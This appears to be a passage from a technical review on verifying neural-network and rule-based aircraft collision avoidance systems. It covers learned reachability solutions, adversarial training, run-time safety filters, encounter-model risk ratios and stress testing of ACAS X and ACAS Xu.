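The test case was the game of two identical vehicles. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network put 0.43% of the volume on the wrong side of the barrier. The collision distance equalled the turn radius in this test, but for two aircraft at 200 ft/s it is only 0.131 of the turn radius. That makes the forced-collision set much thinner, so an error of the same size could matter more.

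Bansal and Tomlin then added a second evader, for a total of nine variables. From some positions that had been found safe when each pair of vehicles was analyzed separately, the pursuer could make the two evaders collide with each other. The planned-airspace methods prevent this chain reaction by keeping drones far apart. Nobody can check the nine-variable solution against a grid.

Later versions train more reliably. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) lists several, including one that builds the condition at $t=0$ into the network's structure and another that starts from short-range planning solutions and handles two opposing players.

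*ConDR* (2026) aims for a network that errs only on the cautious side. The idea rests on a property of the equation. Suppose a smooth function starts no higher than $\ell(x)$ and satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \phi}{\partial t} + \min\big[0,\ H(x,\nabla\phi)\big] \ \ge\ 0$$

everywhere. Then it never exceeds the true value, so it cannot label a forced-collision state as safe.

In the *ConDR* experiments, the evader flies straight until the network's value drops to zero, when the learned escape takes over. *ConDR* compares several methods on pursuit games with three and six variables, using 400 starting states for each training run. Its own networks had the lowest collision rates, in some cases zero, and did not take control more often than the others.

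In these tests, the evader faced one opponent that always turned towards it as hard as possible and another that used the worst-case steering from a single DeepReach network. Every method faced this same DeepReach opponent. Nobody trained an opponent to exploit the weaknesses of the *ConDR* networks, so a collision rate of zero may not hold against one trained that way. The tests with three vehicles and with a quadrotor had no adversary.

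### Bounding the error by sampling

A small loss at sampled points does not limit the error between them, and Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that such errors make guarantees difficult. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, proposed a statistical correction:

1. Draw $N$ random starting states that the network labels safe, and simulate the learned controller from each.
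2. If any simulation ends in a collision, find the highest value that the network gave to a failed start. From now on, accept only states with a value above it.
3. Repeat with fresh states until a whole batch is free of collisions.

If the batches are large enough, namely

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta}+1\right)$$

then, with confidence $1-\beta$, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the accepted states are unsafe. High confidence is cheap because $\beta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Lin and Bansal chose $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\beta = 10^{-16}$, which takes 75,683 simulations per batch. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to one in a million would take almost 76 million.

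They deliberately undertrained one network to see whether the method could repair it. The correction enlarged the region marked unsafe until it covered the true unsafe region, and only 3 of a million new starting states from the accepted set ended in a collision. With three vehicles and nine variables, the correction discarded 26% of the states the network had labelled safe, and five in a million of the remaining states still led to collisions.

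All three vehicles in that test were trying to avoid each other. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work, and their method does not extend easily to that case because each simulation needs a rule for steering the intruder. If the rule is not the worst case for the protected aircraft, some starting states will look safe even though a better intruder could cause a collision from them. The theorem would still hold, but only against the intruder used in the simulations.

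The guarantee also assumes that starting states are drawn at random. If one accepted state in a thousand is unsafe, a random encounter will rarely start in an unsafe state, but a hostile pilot who has studied the controller can choose to start in one every time.

### Training both sides together

*ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) trained a controller and an adversary against each other in simulation. A third network, the critic, estimates the smallest safety margin from the present state onwards. The margin $g$ is roughly the distance to the nearest obstacle and is negative after a collision.

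Suppose the controller takes action $u$ and the adversary takes action $d$, and the state changes from $x$ to $x'$. Training moves the critic's estimate $Q(x,u,d)$ towards the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g(x') + \gamma\,\min\{\,g(x'),\ Q(x',u',d')\,\}$$

where $u'$ and $d'$ are the next actions of the two sides. The minimum expresses that the smallest margin over a whole encounter is either the margin now or one still to come. The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which keeps the training stable. As it approaches 1, the target approaches the one for the exact game. The controller adjusts its actions to raise $Q$, and the adversary adjusts its own to lower it.

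A controller trained this way can become good at beating the latest adversary but lose the ability to beat earlier ones. Hsu and colleagues therefore keep a leaderboard of the best past adversaries and draw from it for each simulated encounter. They also update the adversary more often than the controller, so that the adversary has time to find each new controller's weaknesses.

*MAGICS* (2024) proves that a refined form of this training converges locally to a point where small changes no longer help the adversary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) applies the method to a robot game with 62 observed quantities and 12 control inputs.

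Local convergence does not rule out a stronger adversary that behaves very differently from the trained one. For example, if the ownship makes needless turns, an intruder might learn to follow the ownship's track. Small changes to that path gain the intruder little, so training might stop there, before the intruder learns to cut the corner, which would work better.

### Simulating a chase before each action

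Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Gameplay Filters*, used the trained pair while the robot was operating. Another program, which need not take safety into account, proposes each action. The filter simulates taking that action and then switching to the learned safety controller, with the learned adversary attacking throughout. If the simulated robot reaches a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the safety controller takes over.

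For two identical aircraft, a suitable final state would be one where they are more than 500 ft apart on parallel headings, because the ownship can then copy every turn the intruder makes.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the filter on four-legged robots. A model of such a robot has 36 state variables, far too many for a grid. The simulated adversary could push the robot's body with a force of up to 50 newtons. In the physical tests, people pulled on the robot while it walked, or it crossed rough ground it had not been trained on. The table compares the filter with a simpler one that used only the critic's estimate, and with no filter.

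| Filter | Runs without a fall, pulling | Pulls withstood | Runs without a fall, rough ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chase | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |
| Critic only | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |

With the simulated chase, the robot fell only when the pull peaked at 52.7 newtons or more, just above the limit used in training. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not pull exactly the same way each time.

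In the same experiments, a safety controller trained against the adversary withstood pulls of at least 100 newtons from every direction tested, while one trained with random forces withstood only 43 to 72 newtons. Nguyen and colleagues explain that random forces rarely combine into the worst case, and do so even less often as the number of forces grows. Training against a randomly turning intruder has the same weakness, so the HorizontalCAS networks would probably benefit from training against an adversarial one.

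### A lower bound on the worst intruder

Let $\hat\sigma$ be the strategy of a particular learned intruder and $\pi$ the ownship's controller. The starts from which this intruder causes a collision form a set

$$A_{\hat\sigma} = \{x_0 : \exists\, t\ \text{ such that } x(t) \text{ is an NMAC when the ownship follows } \pi \text{ and the intruder follows } \hat\sigma\}$$

If the learned intruder stays within the bound, every state in this set is also in the controller-unsafe set. Together with the earlier inclusions, this gives

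$$A_{\hat\sigma} \subseteq U_\pi \subseteq G$$

A collision in simulation proves that a start is unsafe, but if the learned intruder causes no collision, a better one still might. The learned intruder therefore gives a lower bound on the controller-unsafe set, whereas the flagged set gives an upper bound.

Hsu and colleagues measured how much their learned adversary missed in a test with a small simulated car on a road with obstacles. The system has five variables, few enough that they could compute the exact solution on a grid of 91 million points. The learned controller failed against the optimal adversary from 10.4% of the states where an optimal controller would have stayed safe. The states in that 10.4% are in the controller-unsafe set but outside the forced-collision set.

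In some states, the learned controller fails against the optimal adversary, which is the true worst case. In simulations against the learned adversary, 12% of these states appeared safe, so the test missed those failures even for this simple system.

The adversary in these experiments represented errors in the car's model and was much weaker than an intruder as capable as the car. In the tests of the run-time filters, it could push the car along or across the road at only 0.1 m/s, while the car drove at 0.4 to 2 m/s. From 395 starting states, against the optimal adversary, the car stayed safe in 94% of runs when the filter relied on the sign of the critic's estimate and in 99% when it simulated a chase against the learned adversary.

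*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) also treats collision avoidance in experiments as support for a formal certificate, not a replacement for one.

Learned intruders are still useful in attempting a proof. If a verifier flags a starting state and a learned intruder causes a collision from it, the flag reflects a real failure of the controller, not the verifier's coarseness. Only solving the pursuit game can show whether another controller could have escaped.

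### Checking every disturbance

Hsu and colleagues point out that a poor controller only makes the filter more cautious, whereas a poor adversary can make an unsafe state look safe. They therefore built a second filter that keeps the learned controller but replaces the learned adversary with every disturbance the bound allows.

The filter first simulates the car's path with no disturbance. It then computes how far any permitted disturbance could push the car off this path, while a simple feedback rule steers it back. If $\mathcal{R}_\tau$ is the set of possible deviations after $\tau$ steps, then

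$$\mathcal{R}_{\tau+1} = A_\tau\mathcal{R}_\tau \,\oplus\, B_\tau\mathcal{D} \,\oplus\, \mathcal{E}_\tau$$

The matrix $A_\tau$ describes how existing deviations grow or shrink. The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains all permitted disturbances, and $B_\tau$ turns them into deviations. The set $\mathcal{E}_\tau$ covers the error from treating the car's motion as linear. The symbol $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The filter allows an action only if the car misses all obstacles for every deviation in these sets.

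Hsu and colleagues prove that the car then stays safe throughout the filter's lookahead period. With a five-second period, it stayed safe in all their test runs. However, the theorem requires a proved bound on the linearisation error, and in the experiments they enlarged the disturbances by 5% instead, so the perfect score is an experimental result. A guarantee for unlimited time would also require the car to end the period in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely.

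An equally capable intruder is a far larger disturbance, but a short calculation suggests that the approach could still work for aircraft. An intruder flying at 200 ft/s must be within $200t$ ft of its starting point after $t$ seconds, however it turns. Suppose an identical ownship meets it head-on, turns at 3° per second until it is flying directly away from the intruder's starting point, and then holds its course. If the aircraft start at least 9,600 ft apart, this fixed plan always keeps the ownship more than 500 ft from every point the intruder could have reached.

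The filter would have to look about 46 seconds ahead, until the ownship completes its turn. After that, an equally fast intruder cannot gain on it.

### Bounding the error everywhere

Another reply to the objection is to prove that the learned value function is nearly correct. A nearly correct value function already accounts for the worst intruder, so no learned adversary is needed. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses a solver to search whole regions of states and times for a point where the network's error at the final time exceeds $\epsilon_1$, or where the network departs from the equation by more than $\epsilon_2$. If the solver finds one, the method trains the network further near that point and searches again.

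If the solver proves that no such point exists, the true value $\phi$ satisfies

$$|\phi_\theta(x,t)-\phi(x,t)| \ \le\ \epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2 s$$

where $s$ is the time remaining. In the head-on example, the chase lasts about 40 seconds. If the network departed from the equation by at most 1 ft per second, an analyst would have to add 40 ft plus $\epsilon_1$ to the required separation. For a ten-minute chase the margin would be 600 ft plus $\epsilon_1$, and for unlimited time there is no finite margin.

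The same margin also covers the controller that steers by the network's gradient, although Solanki and colleagues do not make this argument. At every instant, this controller chooses the turn that is best against the most damaging reply. Whatever the intruder does,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\phi_\theta(x(t),t) \ \ge\ \frac{\partial\phi_\theta}{\partial t} + \min\big[0,\ H(x,\nabla\phi_\theta)\big] \ \ge\ -\epsilon_2$$

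so the network's value can fall by at most $\epsilon_2$ per second. A start with a value above the margin is therefore safe with this particular controller. The argument assumes that the ownship can adjust its turn continuously and knows the state exactly.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrate the method on a point mass pushed along a line, with no opponent. A game between two aircraft would probably be much harder. Its value function has kinks, for example where turning left and turning right are equally good. A smooth network has to round off these kinks, so it may be far from satisfying the equation there even if it fits well elsewhere.

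A Lipschitz certificate relies instead on a limit to how quickly the outcome changes with the starting state. Suppose the ownship avoids the worst-case intruder with 200 ft to spare, and moving the start by 1 ft changes the closest approach by at most 4 ft. Then every start within 50 ft is also safe. Li, Lee and colleagues propose a value function suited to this kind of certificate in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2025).

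A limit on how much the outcome can change with the starting state extends a simulation result to nearby starts, but not to more capable intruders. If the simulated intruder turned left at 3° per second for ten seconds, an intruder that turned right at the same rate would end up about 1,000 ft away from it. The limit may not exist if the controller issues discrete advisories, because a tiny change in the start can switch the advisory from left to right.

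*HJ-Gauss* avoids both grids and training. It adds a small amount of artificial smoothing $\delta$ to the game's equation and then changes variables to turn it into the equation for the spread of heat. The solution of the heat equation is an average over random points $y$ scattered around the state $x$ in a bell curve:

$$\phi(x,s) \approx -\frac{1}{c}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-c\,\ell(y)}\big], \qquad y \sim \mathcal{N}(x,\ \delta s I)$$

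The change of variables is exact only for one simple kind of equation, which does not include those of pursuit games. In these games, $c$ depends on the solution, so the method calculates $c$ from its previous estimate of the solution, computes a new estimate and repeats.

*HJ-Gauss* proposes a certificate based on a bound $E$ on the total error. A state is safe when its computed value is above $E$, unsafe when it is below $-E$, and undetermined otherwise. More samples and more repetitions reduce $E$, but the error from holding $c$ fixed remains.

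That error was large in the two-car test. With a capture radius of 1.5, the maximum difference from a grid solution was 0.70 when the cars had the same heading and 1.35 when their headings differed by 90°. A valid $E$ for the 90° case would have to be at least about 1.35, which would leave any state with a computed closest approach between 0.15 and 2.85 undetermined. The largest errors were close to the barrier, where accuracy matters most.

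The method also ran on a game with 14 pursuers, one evader and 45 variables, using 7.2 megabytes of memory. With equal speeds, successive estimates differed by about 0.03% by the end. This shows that the estimates had converged, but not that they were correct. Few of the states the method evaluated were likely to be near the barrier.

### What training cannot remove

Even if training produced a network that always chose the best possible turn, the controller-unsafe set would shrink only to the forced-collision set, because an identical intruder that starts inside the barrier could still force an NMAC. A controller that can only choose among five advisories once a second has less freedom than the ownship in the exact game, so its forced-collision set is at least as large.

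An intruder that meets Cockayne's two conditions can force a collision from every state, so no training can produce a controller that is safe for unlimited time.

A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the forced-collision set is known. Hsu and colleagues counted only states from which an optimal controller stays safe, so all the failures in their 10.4% are avoidable in principle. The 42% capture rate in the closed field, however, may include starts from which two good pursuers can catch any evader. Further training could reduce that rate, but nobody knows by how much without a solution of the game.

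## Certifying collision avoidance by simulated encounters

The committees that write aviation standards evaluate collision avoidance systems without using the forced-collision set. They compare failure rates with and without the system over the same simulated encounters. An encounter in which no controller could avoid a collision adds equally to both rates. The simulated intruders fly like the aircraft in radar recordings, which seldom pursue other aircraft.

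### Encounters drawn from radar data

An encounter model is a probability distribution over the ways two aircraft come close to each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers built the US models by picking out the close encounters in nine months of radar tracks and fitting two Bayesian networks to them. A Bayesian network is a set of linked probability tables that preserves the dependencies between variables, such as how aircraft tend to fly faster at higher altitudes. The first network generates a starting situation. The second generates the changes from one moment to the next, so running the second repeatedly produces a complete flight path for each aircraft.

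The model generates both paths together for aircraft in contact with air traffic control, because a controller's intervention affects both. It generates each path separately for aircraft flying under visual flight rules, so the intruder cannot react to the ownship.

Rare events need many samples. If the NMAC probability is one in a billion, a reliable estimate takes billions of encounters. Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing dangerous encounters more often than the traffic model $f$ would. If $g$ is the distribution actually used, the estimate from $N$ encounters $e_k$ is

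$$\hat{P}(\text{NMAC}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[e_k \text{ ends in an NMAC}]\ \frac{f(e_k)}{g(e_k)}$$

An encounter drawn a thousand times too often therefore counts as a thousandth of an encounter.

### The risk ratio

Stroeve, in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*, defines the risk ratio as the NMAC probability with the system divided by the NMAC probability without it:

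$$RR = \frac{P(\text{NMAC with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC without it})} = \frac{N_{\text{unresolved}} + N_{\text{induced}}}{N_{\text{without}}}$$

The second form applies when every encounter has equal weight. An unresolved NMAC happens with or without the system, while an induced NMAC happens only with the system, because it moved the ownship into danger. A ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every NMAC, and a ratio above 1 means that it increases the risk of an NMAC.

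Earlier studies cited by Katz and colleagues estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it, and by a factor of about 62 if both carry it and both pilots respond. The corresponding risk ratios (risk with TCAS divided by risk without it) are about 0.125 and 0.016.

Two systems can have the same ratio for different reasons. Here are two invented ones, each tested on the same 10,000 encounters.

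| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| NMACs without the system | 100 | 100 |
| Unresolved NMACs | 12 | 5 |
| Induced NMACs | 0 | 7 |
| Risk ratio | 0.12 | 0.12 |

System B saves 95 of the 100 endangered aircraft and system A saves 88, but system B also causes seven NMACs among the 9,900 encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. The ACAS Xu networks similarly induced the collision in Bak and Tran's tail chase.

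### Results for ACAS X and its networks

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reproduces FAA figures for ACAS Xa, the airliner version, on three sets of encounters. In the largest set, of 75 million encounters, the NMAC probability was 3.627 × 10⁻⁴, 17% lower than with TCAS. In a set of six million it was 20% lower. In a set of 100,000 much more dangerous encounters it was 1.9%, compared with 4.1% for TCAS, a reduction of 54%. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the mix of encounters. In another set, ACAS Xa issued about half as many alerts as TCAS.

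The committee compared the final ACAS Xu design with DAIDALUS, a rule-based reference system for drones. According to the RTCA (2020) minutes, both met all the safety guidelines. ACAS Xu did better on the two more serious categories of lost separation, and DAIDALUS did better on the two milder ones. The committee accepted this in exchange for alert timing that suited pilots and controllers better.

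The neural networks went through similar simulations, and these exposed a fault. The first set of 45 small networks that Julian and colleagues trained had an NMAC probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴, 25% higher than the score table's. There were two causes:

- The table contained a penalty with a sharp edge, which discourages "clear of conflict" while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 ft. The networks could not reproduce the edge, and the attempt spoiled their accuracy elsewhere. Taking the penalty out of the training data and applying it afterwards by formula reduced the probability to 1.564 × 10⁻⁴.
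- Designers adjust the scores in flight, for example to stop a strong turn from ending too soon. Training had widened the gap between the best and second-best scores, so these adjustments no longer changed the advisory. Retraining with the adjustments included brought the probability slightly below the table's.

If all 10 million encounters had equal weight, the table had 1,472 NMACs and the final networks had 1,451. This difference of 21 could easily be chance, since two independent runs of one system would typically differ by about 54. Both systems were tested on the same encounters, which makes the comparison more precise, but Julian and colleagues do not report how many NMACs the systems had in common. The result is good evidence that the networks are about as safe as the table, but weak evidence that they are safer. The study also does not include the NMAC probability without a system,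 which is needed to calculate a risk ratio.

### What the standards require

*A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) explains that a drone's detect-and-avoid system must achieve risk ratios set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). Separate ratios apply to near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and to loss of "well clear", a larger volume that the drone should keep other aircraft out of. Developers show compliance by running fast simulations of each encounter with and without the system. Flight tests and real-time simulations are too slow to supply the statistics, so developers use them to check that the fast simulations are realistic.

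| Standard | Covers | Well-clear volume (horizontal, vertical) |
|---|---|---|
| DO-365C | Larger drones, keeping well clear only | 4,000 ft, 450 ft |
| DO-386 (ACAS Xu) | Larger drones, keeping well clear and avoiding collisions | As in DO-365C |
| F3442 | Smaller drones at low altitude | 2,000 ft, 250 ft |
| DO-396 (ACAS sXu) | Smaller drones, including at higher altitudes | As in F3442 |

The figures for the larger drones include a time threshold of 35 seconds. They apply in en route flight, to intruders that broadcast their position. DO-365C also defines a zone where the hazard is so small that the system must not alert.

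The ACAS Xu standard has been in force in the US since February 2026. The 1,810-page European edition (EUROCAE, 2020) is still listed as current. Neither edition is a standard for neural networks. According to Stroeve, ACAS Xu consists of 582 algorithms and 5 gigabytes of lookup tables. The standard leaves out the decision process and the rewards that produced the tables, so a manufacturer cannot recompute the tables from it.

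General guidance on artificial intelligence exists. Stroeve notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines the term broadly enough to include even the hand-written rules of TCAS, and that its framework calls for human oversight. But as late as October 2025, Katz and colleagues wrote that certifying systems with neural networks "will require new regulatory processes".

### The case for judging by averages

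Collision avoidance systems tested in this way have a good record. Katz and colleagues report that jet traffic grew eightfold between 1970 and 2025, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell nearly a hundredfold, to about one per 650 million flight hours. Air traffic control and training also improved over this period, so TCAS accounts for only part of the fall in risk. The collisions TCAS had to prevent came from errors and misunderstandings, which an encounter model based on ordinary traffic represents reasonably well.

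A worst-case test would also fail every system if it included a faster intruder that meets Cockayne's conditions, so it could not separate good controllers from bad ones.

Weaker intruders cause difficulties too. Suppose two aircraft are about to pass in level flight, 500 ft apart in altitude, when the upper one starts accelerating downward at a quarter of gravity. The lower aircraft gets an alert at once, and its pilot responds five seconds later with the same downward acceleration. By then the intruder has descended 100 ft and is closing at 40 ft/s. Equal acceleration cannot reduce that rate, so the vertical gap falls below 100 ft about 12 seconds after the dive began. To rule this out, the system would have to alert before the intruder maneuvered, which means alerting on every such pass.

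Lee and colleagues found NMACs of this kind in simulation. They point out that pilots almost never fly this way, and that ACAS X could intervene pre-emptively only by alerting more often. Its designers were trying to reduce alerts. In 175,184 encounters between level aircraft exactly 500 ft apart, TCAS issued 14,912 corrective alerts and ACAS Xa issued 9,919.

According to Riedel, needless alerts are dangerous because pilots start to ignore them, each avoidance manoeuvre can disturb other traffic, and some manoeuvres cause collisions. A system that treated every aircraft as a pursuer could therefore make ordinary flying less safe.

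ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024), an FAA-funded study, used eye-tracking glasses and flight tests to measure how well 137 pilots spot other aircraft. It recommends that a drone be at least as safe as two human pilots who look out for and avoid each other. Like the drone, such pilots could not guarantee escape from a determined attacker.

### What an average can hide

Designers adjust ACAS X repeatedly until it performs well in simulation, so any mistake in the simulation can shape the design. Stroeve gives the example of altimeter errors. Validation studies have usually simulated each encounter once with perfect sensors and then added a random altitude error to the final separation, which misses cases where an altimeter error changes the advisory. In one encounter, ACAS Xa told a descending aircraft to reverse into a climb, and the aircraft passed 1,376 ft apart. With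 small sensor errors, it could instead tell the aircraft to descend faster, which led to a near mid-air collision (NMAC).

Simulating the errors throughout the encounter raised the estimated NMAC probability in every set that included manoeuvres. For encounters with turns but no changes in vertical rate, the increase was 63% for ACAS Xa and 5.6% for TCAS. Stroeve suggests that tuning ACAS Xa with the simpler method may have made it less robust. The sets did not weight encounters by how often they occur in real traffic, so the increase in actual risk could be smaller or larger.

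Risk ratios do not capture every failure. For example, an equally fast intruder can obstruct the ownship just by flying straight. In one of Stroeve's simulations, two drones fly at 110 knots on courses 45° apart. One follows the ACAS Xu guidance for keeping well clear, and the other ignores it and flies straight. The first drone repeatedly turns away and back but never gets past. The closest approach is 1.4 km, so there is no NMAC, but the first drone cannot continue its route. When it is faster than the other drone, it passes in front after a detour of 10.6 km.

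The encounter model may also be wrong for the aircraft involved. For ACAS Xu, developers had too few recordings of drones, so they used models of crewed aircraft. Even with the right model, random sampling can miss whole classes of failure, as it missed the ACAS Xu networks' collisions with slower intruders.

A hostile pilot poses a more basic problem, because the NMAC rate would vary with how often one appears. The final networks had an NMAC in about one simulated encounter in 6,900. If one real encounter in 6,900 involved a pursuer that always succeeded, the NMAC rate would double. If one in a million did, it would rise by less than 1%. The dispute between the two approaches depends largely on this frequency, which radar recordings cannot provide because attackers choose when to attack and may do so more often once they know that a method works. Inferring hostility in flight does not remove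 the problem, because an intruder can pretend to comply.

### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for collisions deliberately but prefers the ones that ordinary traffic is most likely to produce. At each step $t$ of a simulated encounter, the search chooses the random events $x_t$, such as a pilot's turn or climb, and tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;+\; \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the encounter ends in an NMAC} \\ -d & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

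Here $p(x_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability density of the event in state $s_t$ under the encounter model, $R_E$ is a reward for reaching an NMAC, and $d$ is the closest distance between the aircraft. Improbable events lower the total, so the search uses them only when they bring the aircraft closer to a collision.

Lee and colleagues used a tree search that spends more time on the most promising sequences of events. It controls only the simulator's random numbers, so it works on software whose internal state is hidden. They applied it to encounters in which every aircraft carried a prototype of ACAS Xa.

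With two aircraft, the search found an NMAC from 18 of 100 starting situations. Plain random simulation, given the same computing time, found none. In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the one told to climb began its climb from below the other. With three aircraft, the search found NMACs from 25 of 100 starts. In some of these, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages about who should climb, and the system assigned all three the same climb rate. The developers already knew of this fault and were working on it.

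Lee and colleagues then searched for encounters in which one system fails and the other does not. They searched from 2,700 starts, kept the ten best results for each, and found 28 NMACs with ACAS X that TCAS avoided and 39 with TCAS that ACAS X avoided. Some of the 28 happened because ACAS X alerts later, which is also how it avoids needless alerts.

This comparison can help explain a failure. If TCAS avoids a collision from the same starting position, the collision was probably avoidable. The comparison is not conclusive, because the simulated pilots can behave differently in the two runs once the advisories differ.

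The method rarely produces a pursuer, because a long series of well-aimed turns is very improbable under the encounter model. Multiplying the log-probability term by a weight $\lambda$ below 1, which Lee and colleagues do not do, could change this. At $\lambda = 1$, the search looks for likely accidents. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, the search permits any motion the simulator allows, and the intruder becomes an adversary like those used to train controllers. Intermediate values would show how purposeful an intruder has to be before the system fails.

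| Method | Claim it can support | Claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated encounters | NMACs are rare in traffic like the model's, and rarer than without the system | The system is safe from a given start, or against a pursuer |
| Adaptive stress testing | These failures exist in the simulator, and this one is likelier than that one | No other failures exist, or the overall NMAC rate is low |
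| Closed-loop verification | No intruder within the bound can cause an NMAC from the starts covered | Real intruders stay within the bound |
| Solving the pursuit game | Some controller can escape from this start, or none can | A particular network escapes |

A proof and an encounter model can also work together. If a network is proved safe for certain starts and a certain intruder bound, an NMAC requires an encounter that falls outside one or the other. Therefore

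$$P(\text{NMAC}) \le P(\text{start not covered, or intruder exceeds the bound})$$

One can estimate the right-hand side from the encounter model without simulating the network. To match the ACAS Xu networks' simulated NMAC rate, a proof would need a bound that intruders exceed in fewer than one encounter in 6,900. The HorizontalCAS proof would fall far short of this because it allows the intruder to turn at no more than 0.2° per second, which an ordinary turn exceeds.
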